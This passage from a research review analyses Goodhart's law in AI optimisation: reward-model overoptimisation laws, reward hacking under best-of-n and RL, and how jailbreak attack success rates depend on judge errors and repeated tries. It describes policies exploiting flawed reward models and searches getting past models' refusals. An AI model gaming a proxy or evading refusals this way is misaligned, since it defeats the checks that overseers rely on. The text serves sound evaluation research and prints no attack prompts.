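If the proxy and the outcome are jointly normal and their covariance is positive among ordinary candidates, the expected outcome keeps rising however long the search runs, because the linear relation between them is the same at every score. It can start to fall only if that relation changes among high-scoring candidates.

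### Benign, weak and strong regimes

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) introduced the distinction between a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, and a strong one, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi later added the benign case and redefined the other two by where the outcome ends up. The table uses the later definitions.

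| Outcome and error | Outcome as the threshold rises | Regime | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly normal, outcome varies more than error | Rises without limit | Benign | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Outcome uniform from 0 to 1, independent exponential error | Rises, then stays level | Weak | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Outcome uniform from 0 to 1, independent power-law error | Rises, then falls back to its starting value | Weak (strong in the 2024 paper) | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
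| Outcome exponential, heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when the outcome is low | Falls to its minimum | Strong | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Outcome unbounded below, error with a heavier tail when the outcome is worse | Falls without limit | Strong | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

If scores no longer predict quality among the best few candidates, the search has not necessarily gone wrong, because this can also happen in the benign case.

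In the exponential case, the search gains less when the error is larger. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula, an outcome that starts at 0.50 levels off at 0.90 if the error averages 0.1, and at 0.58 if it averages 1. In the last row, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every outcome, so checking only its average and variance would not reveal a problem.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how selective a searcher can safely be. They suggest that with a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and outcome, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates may do harm, and that selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. That would rule out nearly every search in use. But this estimate is for a bounded outcome with power-law errors. When they gave the outcome a power-law tail too, harm in their example began only when selecting about the top one in four million candidates,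 and with normal errors it never begins.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues from these results that a strong regime is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. The second claim has some support, since neither a correlation nor a pairwise test on ordinary candidates reveals the turning point. The first claim goes further than the theorems, which establish what follows from a given kind of error, because finding out which kind a real proxy has requires measurement. Most of the theorems also describe unlimited optimisation, but a turning point at a billion candidates would not affect a search that stops at a thousand.

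### Where the proxy was never accurate

A proxy without noise can also mislead a long search if it is accurate for ordinary candidates but wrong for extreme ones. Suppose scores are standard normal and the outcome equals the score up to 3. Beyond 3, each additional point of score lowers the outcome by a point, much as longer answers might be better only up to some length. Only about one candidate in 740 scores above 3, so a check on a hundred random candidates would most likely show no difference between score and outcome.

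Best-of-100 has a 13% chance of including a candidate that scores above 3, and best-of-1,000 has a 74% chance. The expected outcome peaks at about 2.7 with about 500 draws and drops to about 2.1 with 10,000. The winner would be worse than an average unselected candidate only if its score exceeded 6, which happens about once in a billion draws. In this example, independent sampling overoptimises fairly soon but would need an enormous number of draws to end in reward hacking.

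### Yes-or-no scores

Many searches use a judge that only accepts or rejects. The winning candidate then has no score that could be inflated, and any errors are false positives.

Suppose one in 10,000 answers to a request is a real success, and the judge accepts every real success but also 0.1% of the other answers. In 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one false success is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. False successes are ten times as common as real ones, so only about 9% of the judge's positive verdicts are correct.

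*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) writes the chance that such a search really succeeds as the chance that the judge accepts something, multiplied by the precision of its acceptances. With up to 1,000 tries on this request, the search reports success 67% of the time and really succeeds 6% of the time. With unlimited tries, those figures rise to 100% and 9%. The gap widens because a longer search gives the judge more chances to accept something, while precision stays at 9%.

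Across many requests, precision itself falls as the search gets longer. Suppose 500 requests have a 10% chance of real success on each try and another 500 have no chance, with the same judge as before. The search on each request stops once the judge accepts a try.

| Tries allowed per request | Reported successes | Real successes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 548 | 496 | 90% |
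| 1,000 | 816 | 496 | 61% |

The search finishes all the feasible requests within the first hundred tries. After that, every new success is false, yet the reported success rate climbs from 55% to 82%.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on mathematics problems in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier had accepted at least one attempt and rejected at least one. Experts then rechecked a sample of the accepted solutions and judged 28% incorrect for problems that took two attempts, 35% for those that took three or four, and 49% for those that took five to eight. A language model that rechecked the solutions found the same trend but judged only 7%, 10% and 13% incorrect.

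Even a modest error rate can do substantial harm when real successes are common. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a test on 512 school mathematics problems with 32 sampled answers each. A perfect verifier picked a correct answer for 77% of the problems. Flipping 10% of its verdicts cut this to 53%, and flipping 30% cut it to 29%. With half the verdicts flipped, the result was 21%, the same as choosing at random. If answers to every problem had the same 21% chance of being correct, the precision formula would predict about 70% with 10% of verdicts flipped. The real figure is lower because problems differ in difficulty, and on the hard ones false acceptances outnumber the correct answers.

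These calculations assume that the judge's mistakes are independent across tries. If a judge always gives a false positive on one request in a thousand and never on the others, its average false-positive rate is still 0.1%, but extra tries add no false successes. Real judges presumably fall between these two cases, so the 63% is closer to an upper estimate.

### When each step starts from the last winner

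In a chained search, unlike in best-of-n, the winner's error carries over into the next step.

Suppose each step tries ten random edits and keeps the one with the highest score. Each edit changes the outcome and the score's error by independent standard normal amounts. By the best-of-10 figures, each step adds an average of 1.09 to the outcome and 1.09 to the gap between score and outcome. After 100 steps, or 1,000 scored candidates, both total about 109, whereas one round of best-of-1,000 would add 2.29 to each. Chaining steps makes the search far more powerful, and the gap grows in proportion to the number of steps.

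Real candidates don't keep improving like that, because the better a candidate gets, the more likely a random edit is to damage it. Suppose the average edit now lowers the outcome by 1.5 points, with everything else unchanged. The best-scoring of ten edits then changes the outcome by −1.5 + 1.09 = −0.41 points and the error by +1.09, so the score rises by 0.68 per step while the outcome falls. On average, the same thing happens whenever the average edit lowers the outcome by between 1.09 and 2.18 points.

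Here the outcome falls even though every error is normal, unbiased and independent of the outcome. Best-of-n could not cause such a fall with errors like these. The highest-scoring edit is the best choice among the ten, but making no edit would be better. A searcher who knew the average damage could apply Smith and Winkler's adjustment, which here means accepting only edits that raise the score by more than 1.5.

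The example assumes that a candidate's scoring error persists when the judge scores it again, as it would if the error came from the judge's tendency to overrate flattery. Random scoring errors do not build up in this way if the search rescores the current winner at each step. If the search instead keeps a score that was high by chance as the one to beat, it may reject real improvements and stall.

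Chaining also moves a search away from typical candidates much faster than independent sampling does. In the example of the proxy that fails beyond a score of 3, independent draws need about a billion tries to reach 6. A chain that shifts the whole distribution of candidates by 0.1 per step gets there in 60 steps. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, but roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. A steady shift would produce this quadratic growth, because a normal distribution shifted by $\mu$ standard deviations has a KL divergence of $\mu^2/2$ nats from the original.

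With yes-or-no scores, wrongly accepted results accumulate. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical model of discovery by AI, describes a search that keeps whatever its verifier accepts and generates new candidates from what it has kept. If 1% of acceptances are false, a chain of 100 accepted steps has a 37% chance of containing no false one, and every step after the first false one may build on it. In the model, anchoring the generator to its original distribution limits how far false results can distort later candidates, but it does not remove them from what the search has kept.

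## How reward-model scores and outcomes part under optimisation

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation against real reward models in 2022, and many later studies copy their design.

### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring how the outcome changes during a search requires people to judge answers at many search lengths, and the differences are small enough that each length needs many judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided the expense of human judgements by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, and defined the outcome as that model's score, called the "gold" score.

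A language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model marked the answer it scored higher in each pair, which gave 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score during optimisation. They measured gold scores in standard deviations, with the starting policy's average set to zero.

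With both methods the gold score rose to a peak and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising.

### Two fitted laws

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and settled on these for the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ take different values for each method and proxy. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the outcome improves at first and $b$ how fast the improvement wears away. (The reinforcement-learning law has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right very close to the start.)

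Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, $a - 2bd = 0$, so the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$ and its height is $a^2/(4b)$. The gain falls to zero at $d = a/b$, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, $a - b\log d - b = 0$, so the peak is at $\log d = a/b - 1$ and its height is $b$ times that $d$. The gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Past those points, the laws predict reward hacking.

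This example uses best-of-n with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, which are illustrative values rather than fitted ones. The KL divergence for $n$ draws is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

| Draws (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

In this example, anything from about 17 to about 2,800 draws gets at least 90% of the best possible gain, so a searcher who overshoots the peak by a factor of ten loses little. The gain doesn't fall to zero until 24 million draws.

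*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the conversion formula gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. At 24 million draws, every answer would need a probability far below one in 600 trillion, which is plausible for a long essay but impossible for a one-word reply. The formula may therefore overstate the distances. The best-of-n law still describes how gain varies with n, because Gao and colleagues computed $d$ from n with the same formula.

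Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using searches of up to 1,000 draws, about 6 nats. They then tested it on a search of up to 60,000 draws, about 10 nats, and it predicted the gold scores well. In the illustrative table, the decline becomes plain between about 6 and 10 nats. They tested the reinforcement-learning law less strictly, by fitting it to the early part of existing curves and extending it. They found no satisfactory law for the proxy scores.

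### Why the outcome turns down

If the noise in the previous section's selection formula is independent and normal, the outcome grows roughly with the square root of KL divergence, which accounts for the $a\,d$ term. Gao and colleagues attributed the $b$ term mainly to extremal Goodhart, but they did not test this explanation directly.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) measured how often a proxy reward model agreed with a larger gold model on answers that a policy wrote during reinforcement learning. It paired each answer with the starting policy's answer to the same prompt. The two models agreed on 72% to 76% of pairs when the new answer contained no token that was very improbable given the proxy's training data. Agreement fell to between 58% and 62%, not far above the 50% expected by chance, when the new answer contained at least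 one such token. These answers became more common as training went on, so the policy was producing more of the answers that the proxy judged less reliably.

### Comparing methods

Reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence than best-of-n, so equal values of $d$ in the two laws don't mean equal amounts of optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods look much more alike when optimisation is measured by proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but later peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n. Proxy scores can be compared this way only between searches against the same proxy.

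### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies did better. As the reward model grew, $b$ shrank smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and for reinforcement learning a single value of $a$ fit every size. The researchers could therefore predict peak gold scores for different sizes. In the example above, lowering $b$ from 0.25 to 0.20 raises the peak gain from 1.00 to 1.25 but moves it from about 150 draws to about 1,400, so getting the full benefit of a better proxy requires a longer search.

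More training data also helped, but reward models of every size barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved results, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how $a$ and $b$ depend on the amount of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for that missing law using current models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and searched up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score a search reached grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted only slightly better (R² = 0.992) than $\log M$ (0.990). The advantage of the square root was clearer for the larger proxies.

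Their theoretical argument treats answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the policy may move at most K nats, and a share $p$ of all possible answers suits any given prompt, the gain in outcome is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit, the square root of KL divergence, applies to short searches, and the second applies to longer ones because the comparisons hold no more information about which answers are good. Best-of-n reaches a KL divergence of about $\ln n$ nats, so the number of draws worth making in this model rises with the amount of data, at a rate somewhere between $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$.

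This explains why the outcome levels off, but not why it falls. The proxy in the proof is the best estimate the data allow, so on average it does not overstate the value of the output it scores highest. Any fall must come from reward models that use their data less well, as trained networks evidently do.

### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that a reward model's loss on a fixed test set predicts how well it stands up to optimisation. Proxy reward models with equal test loss gave similar results, whether they reached that loss through model size or through the amount of training data.

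In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied judges that write out their verdicts. They trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to imitate a 32-billion-parameter gold judge of short stories, then used them to train story-writing policies. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on the test set than judges that answered at once, but the policies they trained peaked lower in seven of eight matched settings. The average difference in peak was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means losing about two comparisons in three. These policies also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for the others.

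The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. But a similar thing happened within a single training run, where a reasoning judge with 79.2% test accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

Size was a safer guide than test accuracy. Bigger judges generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

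The evidence on policy size is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started higher and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. In Raychev's experiments with reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around training step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the smaller ones at about step 460, near the end of the run. Both results could be right, because training steps and KL divergence measure different things. However, Gao and colleagues' comparison of two policy sizes is weak support for a general claim.

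### Training without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of answers that people have compared. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with a coefficient that keeps the policy near the reference policy. One might hope that having no proxy to exploit would prevent overoptimisation.

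In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. GPT-4 then compared their summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a weak KL constraint often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods.

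There is still a proxy here, because the policy's own probabilities amount to an implicit reward model fitted to the comparisons. Enlarging the policy therefore also enlarges the proxy, which may explain why policy size mattered more than it did for Gao and colleagues.

The reinforcement-learning law fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, which is the best-of-n law, did about as well. The data therefore support a rise followed by a fall, but they aren't enough to choose between the two formulas. Not every imperfect proxy produces this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points to the other curves that Khalaf and colleagues derived for best-of-n, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

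### Retraining the reward model along the way

If a proxy fails on answers it has never seen, the obvious repair is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and train the reward model again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law implies for this. Suppose $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$. Each round adds $(d/k)(a - b\log(d/k))$, and the total is

$$d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

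Retraining therefore adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gain. At the distance where a single round would peak, this multiplies the gain by $1 + \log k$, so four rounds would give about 2.4 times as much as one. This calculation, which Gao and colleagues did not test, assumes that distances add across rounds and that $a$ and $b$ stay the same.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, smaller proxies and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero past about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive past that point, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method the researchers tried.

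Pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting each round from the original policy worked best. Runs that continued from the latest policy overoptimised early, and their average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with a freshly trained reward model. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers losing variety, which leaves later training little to select from.

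None of this confirms the figure of 2.4. Distances from separate rounds can't be summed when each round restarts from the original policy, and pooling the comparisons gives each new reward model more data, so $b$ presumably shrinks. The variant that failed was the one that continued from the latest policy, which matches the assumptions most closely.

### When the stand-in for people is itself a model

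Nearly all of these curves show one model's score diverging from another's. Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy to mimic how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains. But a large reward model has its own errors, and these count as part of the outcome in this design.

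An example in Gao and colleagues' paper illustrates this point, apparently unintentionally. The policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Its best of 10 answers was a sponge, which is correct, and its best of 30,000 was a pothole. The gold model gave the sponge 0.48 and the pothole 0.55, so the longer search counts as an improvement on this question.

The story-writing experiments raise the same doubt on a larger scale. In one setting, the gold judge rated the policy highly even though 94% of its stories opened with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare stories from the two kinds of training, the apparent winner won only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to even to show which training was better. They present their main result as relative to their gold judge.

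Human judgements provide the best evidence that optimising against a reward model first improves outcomes and then worsens them. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on crowdworkers' comparisons, optimised a 7-billion-parameter model against those reward models, and had crowdworkers judge the results. The human win rate rose and then fell as optimisation continued, with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

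Dubois and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4 in place of the crowdworkers, and the decline vanished. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%), so it would have passed a check on agreement. But it was more consistent than the human judges. When the researchers used 13 varied simulated judges and flipped a quarter of their verdicts at random, the decline returned. Noisy labels presumably make a worse reward model, which is then easier to exploit. Noise can't be the only cause, though, because the outcome also fell in Gao's experiments, where the gold labels were perfectly consistent.

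A stand-in for human judgement can mislead by rewarding answers that people would reject or by hiding a decline that people would notice. The shape of the curve seems fairly reliable, but I would not assume that the fitted values of $a$ and $b$ apply to human judgement.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, estimate such coefficients directly from human ratings. They prove that for small KL divergences the gain in human rating is approximately $A\,d + B\,d^2$, the same form as the best-of-n law, and they calculate A and B from items rated by several people. Their forecasts beat simpler ones on held-out items. However, they tested the forecasts only up to 0.10 nats, less than the 0.19 nats reached by choosing the better of two answers, and their method does not predict where the outcome will peak.

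## What adversarial prompt search measures and what it achieves

The reward-model experiments used one proxy for one outcome, but an adversarial prompt search usually relies on a chain of proxies, each standing in for the next. As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse arithmetic, and someone searches for prompts that get it to answer anyway.

| Measure | What a good score means here | What it leaves open |
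|---|---|---|
| Loss on an expected opening | The answer probably begins "The total is" | Whether a sum follows |
| A judge's verdict | A second model classes the reply as an answer | Whether the judge is right |
| A person's verdict | A reader agrees that the model answered | Whether the total is correct |
| Usefulness of the content | The total is correct | Whether a calculator would have done as well |

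Each measure usually takes more work to check than the one above it, and checking usefulness may take an expert or an experiment. Searches therefore optimise the loss or the judge's verdict. Papers mostly report an attack success rate, the share of test requests on which a judge counts the search as successful, but a developer who wants to know how dangerous a model is needs the last measure.

The success rates at each step of the chain multiply. If the judge counts 80% of requests as successes, readers confirm half of those, and 60% of the confirmed answers are correct, the search has actually succeeded on 24% of requests.

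### From the opening to the content

In *AdvPrefix* (2024), Zhu, Amos and others report that a model's answer can be incomplete or off topic even when the loss on its opening is close to zero. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), Beyer, Scholten and colleagues found that many optimisation strategies barely changed how harmful a model's outputs were, and that the most effective one mainly reduced how often the model refused.

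Of the two factors described earlier, the search raises the opening factor and leaves the continuation factor roughly unchanged. Under this pattern, the outcome levels off once few refusals remain, but it does not fall.

Many early studies scored answers by whether the model had refused, which they checked by searching for stock phrases of apology. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared this score with human judgement. Five people rated 1,361 answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers came from four models and covered 17 jailbreak methods, which are ways of writing prompts to get round a model's refusals. On average, phrase matching scored the answers 0.48 higher than the human raters did.

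An error of that size matters more because it affected some methods more than others. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ranking of methods by phrase matching had a correlation of −0.39 with the ranking by people, so methods that did better on refusals tended to produce answers that people rated worse.

Souly and colleagues proposed a judge that also scores what the answer contains:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

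The judge rates refusal as either 0 or 1, and rates specificity and convincingness on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that does not refuse but is neither specific nor convincing scores zero, the same as a refusal. The judge's average error was about 0.01, and its ranking of methods had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking. HarmBench, a rival judge, had an average error of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.82. On this evidence, a careful judge was a good substitute for a human reader.

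### Judges against human readers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion. It tested four open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests, using five ways of prompting them, one of which was simply to ask. People labelled 6,642 of the answers. (The paper also gives the total as 6,442, but its two batches of 2,370 and 4,272 add up to the larger number.) The labels seem reliable, because when the researchers reviewed 90 of the outside labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

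The labellers rated 1,437 answers harmful and 5,205 harmless. That is 22% harmful, although the paper prints 78%. The counts are more likely to be right than the percentages, because the paper also says the number of answers falls from the harmless end of the scale to the harmful end.

The researchers then drew a balanced set of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. Four judges averaged 53% or 57% accuracy (the paper gives both figures). HarmBench correctly classified 45% of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to plain requests, and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

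Moving the threshold between "harmful" and "harmless" would not have helped. One judge, JailJudge, gave a random harmful answer a higher score than a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the prompting method.

These figures cover only answers that StrongREJECT's judge had already marked as harmful, because the researchers labelled only those to save labour. Suppose a search produces 1,000 answers, of which 900 are plain refusals that any judge recognises and 100 are flagged by the first judge. If a second judge is right about 55 of the flagged answers, its accuracy is 55% on those and 95.5% overall. A judge can therefore agree closely with people in ordinary validation tests and still be near chance on the flagged answers.

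The paper attributes the judges' low accuracy to differences between the answers researchers use to validate judges and the answers adversarial prompts produce. That is probably part of the explanation, but the judges also did badly on answers to plain requests. The filter may explain more of the low accuracy, because it applied to every answer. It kept answers that one judge had graded wrongly, and judges with similar training are likely to make the same mistakes.

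Other results in the paper support this. The researchers checked how often each judge was right on answers that all the other judges had got wrong. If judges erred independently, this accuracy would have stayed between 50% and 59%, but the paper reports 17% to 30%. On several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong, so a panel of such judges would add little protection.

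*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two existing sets of human labels and found most of them much more accurate. On 400 answers that included refusals, HarmBench was right 88% of the time and StrongREJECT 90%. The best judge, JADES, breaks a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It was right 92% of the time on this set and 95% on a second set of 330 answers without refusals.

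The second set shows that excluding refusals alone does not reduce judges to chance performance. The remaining difference is that nobody had selected Mu's answers because a judge had accepted them. But Mu's sets are small, and each comes from a paper that also proposed one of the judges being compared, such as JADES.

When a search rarely succeeds, most of the answers accepted by even a judge as good as JADES can be failures. In the second set, 73 answers were real successes and 257 were not. The reported rates imply that JADES accepted 67 of the successes and 10 of the others. Its precision, the share of its positive verdicts that people confirm, was therefore 87%. If only one answer in a hundred had been a real success, the same error rates would have given a precision of 19%.

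*A Coin Flip for Safety* also tracked human ratings over the course of optimisation and found no consistent rise in harmfulness at later stages. However, these ratings cover only the answers left after the filter had removed refusals. If a search turns refusals into answers that are as likely to be harmful as the others, the number of accepted answers rises while the share that people confirm as harmful stays flat. If that share stayed at 30%, doubling the accepted answers would double the real successes. The flat ratings are therefore consistent with Beyer and colleagues' finding about refusals, and they do not show that optimisation achieved nothing.

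### What a positive verdict is worth

The simplest correction multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision. Suppose one method has a reported rate of 90% and a judge precision of 0.2, and another has a reported rate of 50% and a judge precision of 0.6. The corrected rates are 18% and 30%, so the order reverses. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the method with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after correction. That method relied most on repeated tries, up to 10,000 per request, which gives false positives the most chances to accumulate.

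This correction suits a search that stops at its first positive verdict. If the judge accepts $K$ answers to the same request, and each acceptance has an independent probability $p$ of being right, the chance that at least one is a real success is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.3$, the probability is 0.30 after one positive verdict and 0.83 after five. A searcher who continues after the first positive verdict can therefore get fairly strong evidence from a weak judge.

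The formula depends heavily on the judge's errors being independent. The table compares three judges, each with an average precision of 0.3 on single verdicts. The first makes independent errors. The second has a precision of 0.55 on half the requests and 0.05 on the other half. The third is always right on 30% of requests and always wrong on the rest.

| Positive verdicts on one request | Independent errors | Two kinds of request | Always right or always wrong |
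|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Real judges probably resemble the second more than the first, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judge accuracy varied widely between requests. Five acceptances are better evidence than one, but 0.83 is optimistic.

Beyer and colleagues checked whether repeated sampling merely exploits the judge's errors. Two people graded 400 answers that StrongREJECT's judge had accepted. They confirmed 59% of the answers from runs with one sample per request. They confirmed 54% of the answers most likely to be flukes, which came from runs where the judge had accepted only one of many samples.

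After correction, repeated sampling still had a much higher success rate. For one method against Llama-3.1-8B, the corrected rate was 25% with one answer and 62% with fifty. False positives often affected the repeated-sampling results less than the single-answer results, because most successful runs contained several accepted answers. At a precision of 0.59, the chance that five independent acceptances were all wrong would be only about 1%.

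The two papers' apparent disagreement about repeated sampling arises mostly because they correct for different situations. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies by precision once, which assumes that each reported success rests on a single accepted answer. That assumption is reasonable for a search that finds one positive in thousands of tries. Beyer and colleagues drew fifty answers and counted every acceptance. In both papers a single positive verdict is weak evidence, so a success rate means little unless the researchers also report how many accepted answers each success is based on.

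In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people confirmed only 22% of a StrongREJECT judge's positive verdicts, less than half the share in the other check, which also used a StrongREJECT judge. The mix of methods may explain part of the gap, since Beyer and colleagues' corrected results leave out the method with up to 10,000 tries. The labellers in the two checks also followed different instructions.

Beyer and colleagues call their corrected rates a lower bound because they ignored successes that the judge missed. That would hold if the judge's errors were independent within a request. If the judge tends to misclassify every answer to certain requests, the true rate could be lower than their bound.

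### Once in 392 tries

Two success rates may not be comparable even if the judge is perfect. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method produced 392 answers to each request and in effect succeeded if any of them passed, while the second produced only one answer to each request.

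If each try succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is $1-(1-q)^{392}$. This is 32% when $q$ is one in a thousand, and 98% when $q$ is one in a hundred. A method that succeeds on 1% of tries but gets 392 of them could therefore outscore a method that succeeds on 90% of tries but gets only one, so comparing their scores does not show which method writes better prompts.

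The rates can also differ when average single-try success is the same. Suppose two models each comply on 20% of single tries. The first always complies with the same fifth of requests and never with the others, while the second has a 20% chance of complying on each try, whatever the request. Over 49 tries per request, the first still complies with 20% of requests and the second with practically all of them.

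Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they varied how randomly a Llama 2 model chose its words. The success rate on a single try stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose with randomness. More random sampling made success less likely on many requests but raised others from almost no chance to a small one. Over many tries, the second effect outweighed the first.

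They also repeated 160 requests 50 times each with no adversarial method, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 methods in an earlier evaluation had scored 88% against the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the reported effect of elaborate methods may come from the number of tries.

Both measures are valid. Success on a single try describes what one person asking once would get, while success at least once in many tries describes a persistent attacker, or a model with so many users that rare answers appear every day. Beyer and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should measure success over many tries. The choice can reverse a ranking. Against one method, they found the small Gemma model safer than Llama-3.1-8B on a single try but less safe over fifty.

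Judge error adds a separate problem. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of failures that it accepts. For single tries, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected reported rate as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two systems are equally safe, with $\alpha = 0.5$, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The reported attack success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that the judge counts 76% of successes and 16% of failures as successes on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Although the judge is equally accurate on both systems, it underestimates the attack success rate on the first and overestimates it on the second, which makes the second look less safe.

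Correcting for precision does not remove the difference either. Precision multiplied by the reported rate equals $\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha$, which is 0.38 for the first system and 0.45 for the second. That removes the false positives but not the effect of missed successes. Solving the formula for the true rate gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}},$$

which returns 0.5 for both. It requires human labels of rejected answers as well as accepted ones, and separate error rates for each system. It also breaks down for a judge at chance level. TPR and FPR are then equal, so the reported rate would be the same whatever the true rate was.

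Judges' error rates can differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified one Claude model's distinctive refusals as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models. Error rates may also differ between methods if some prompts produce more of the confused answers that judges tend to accept.

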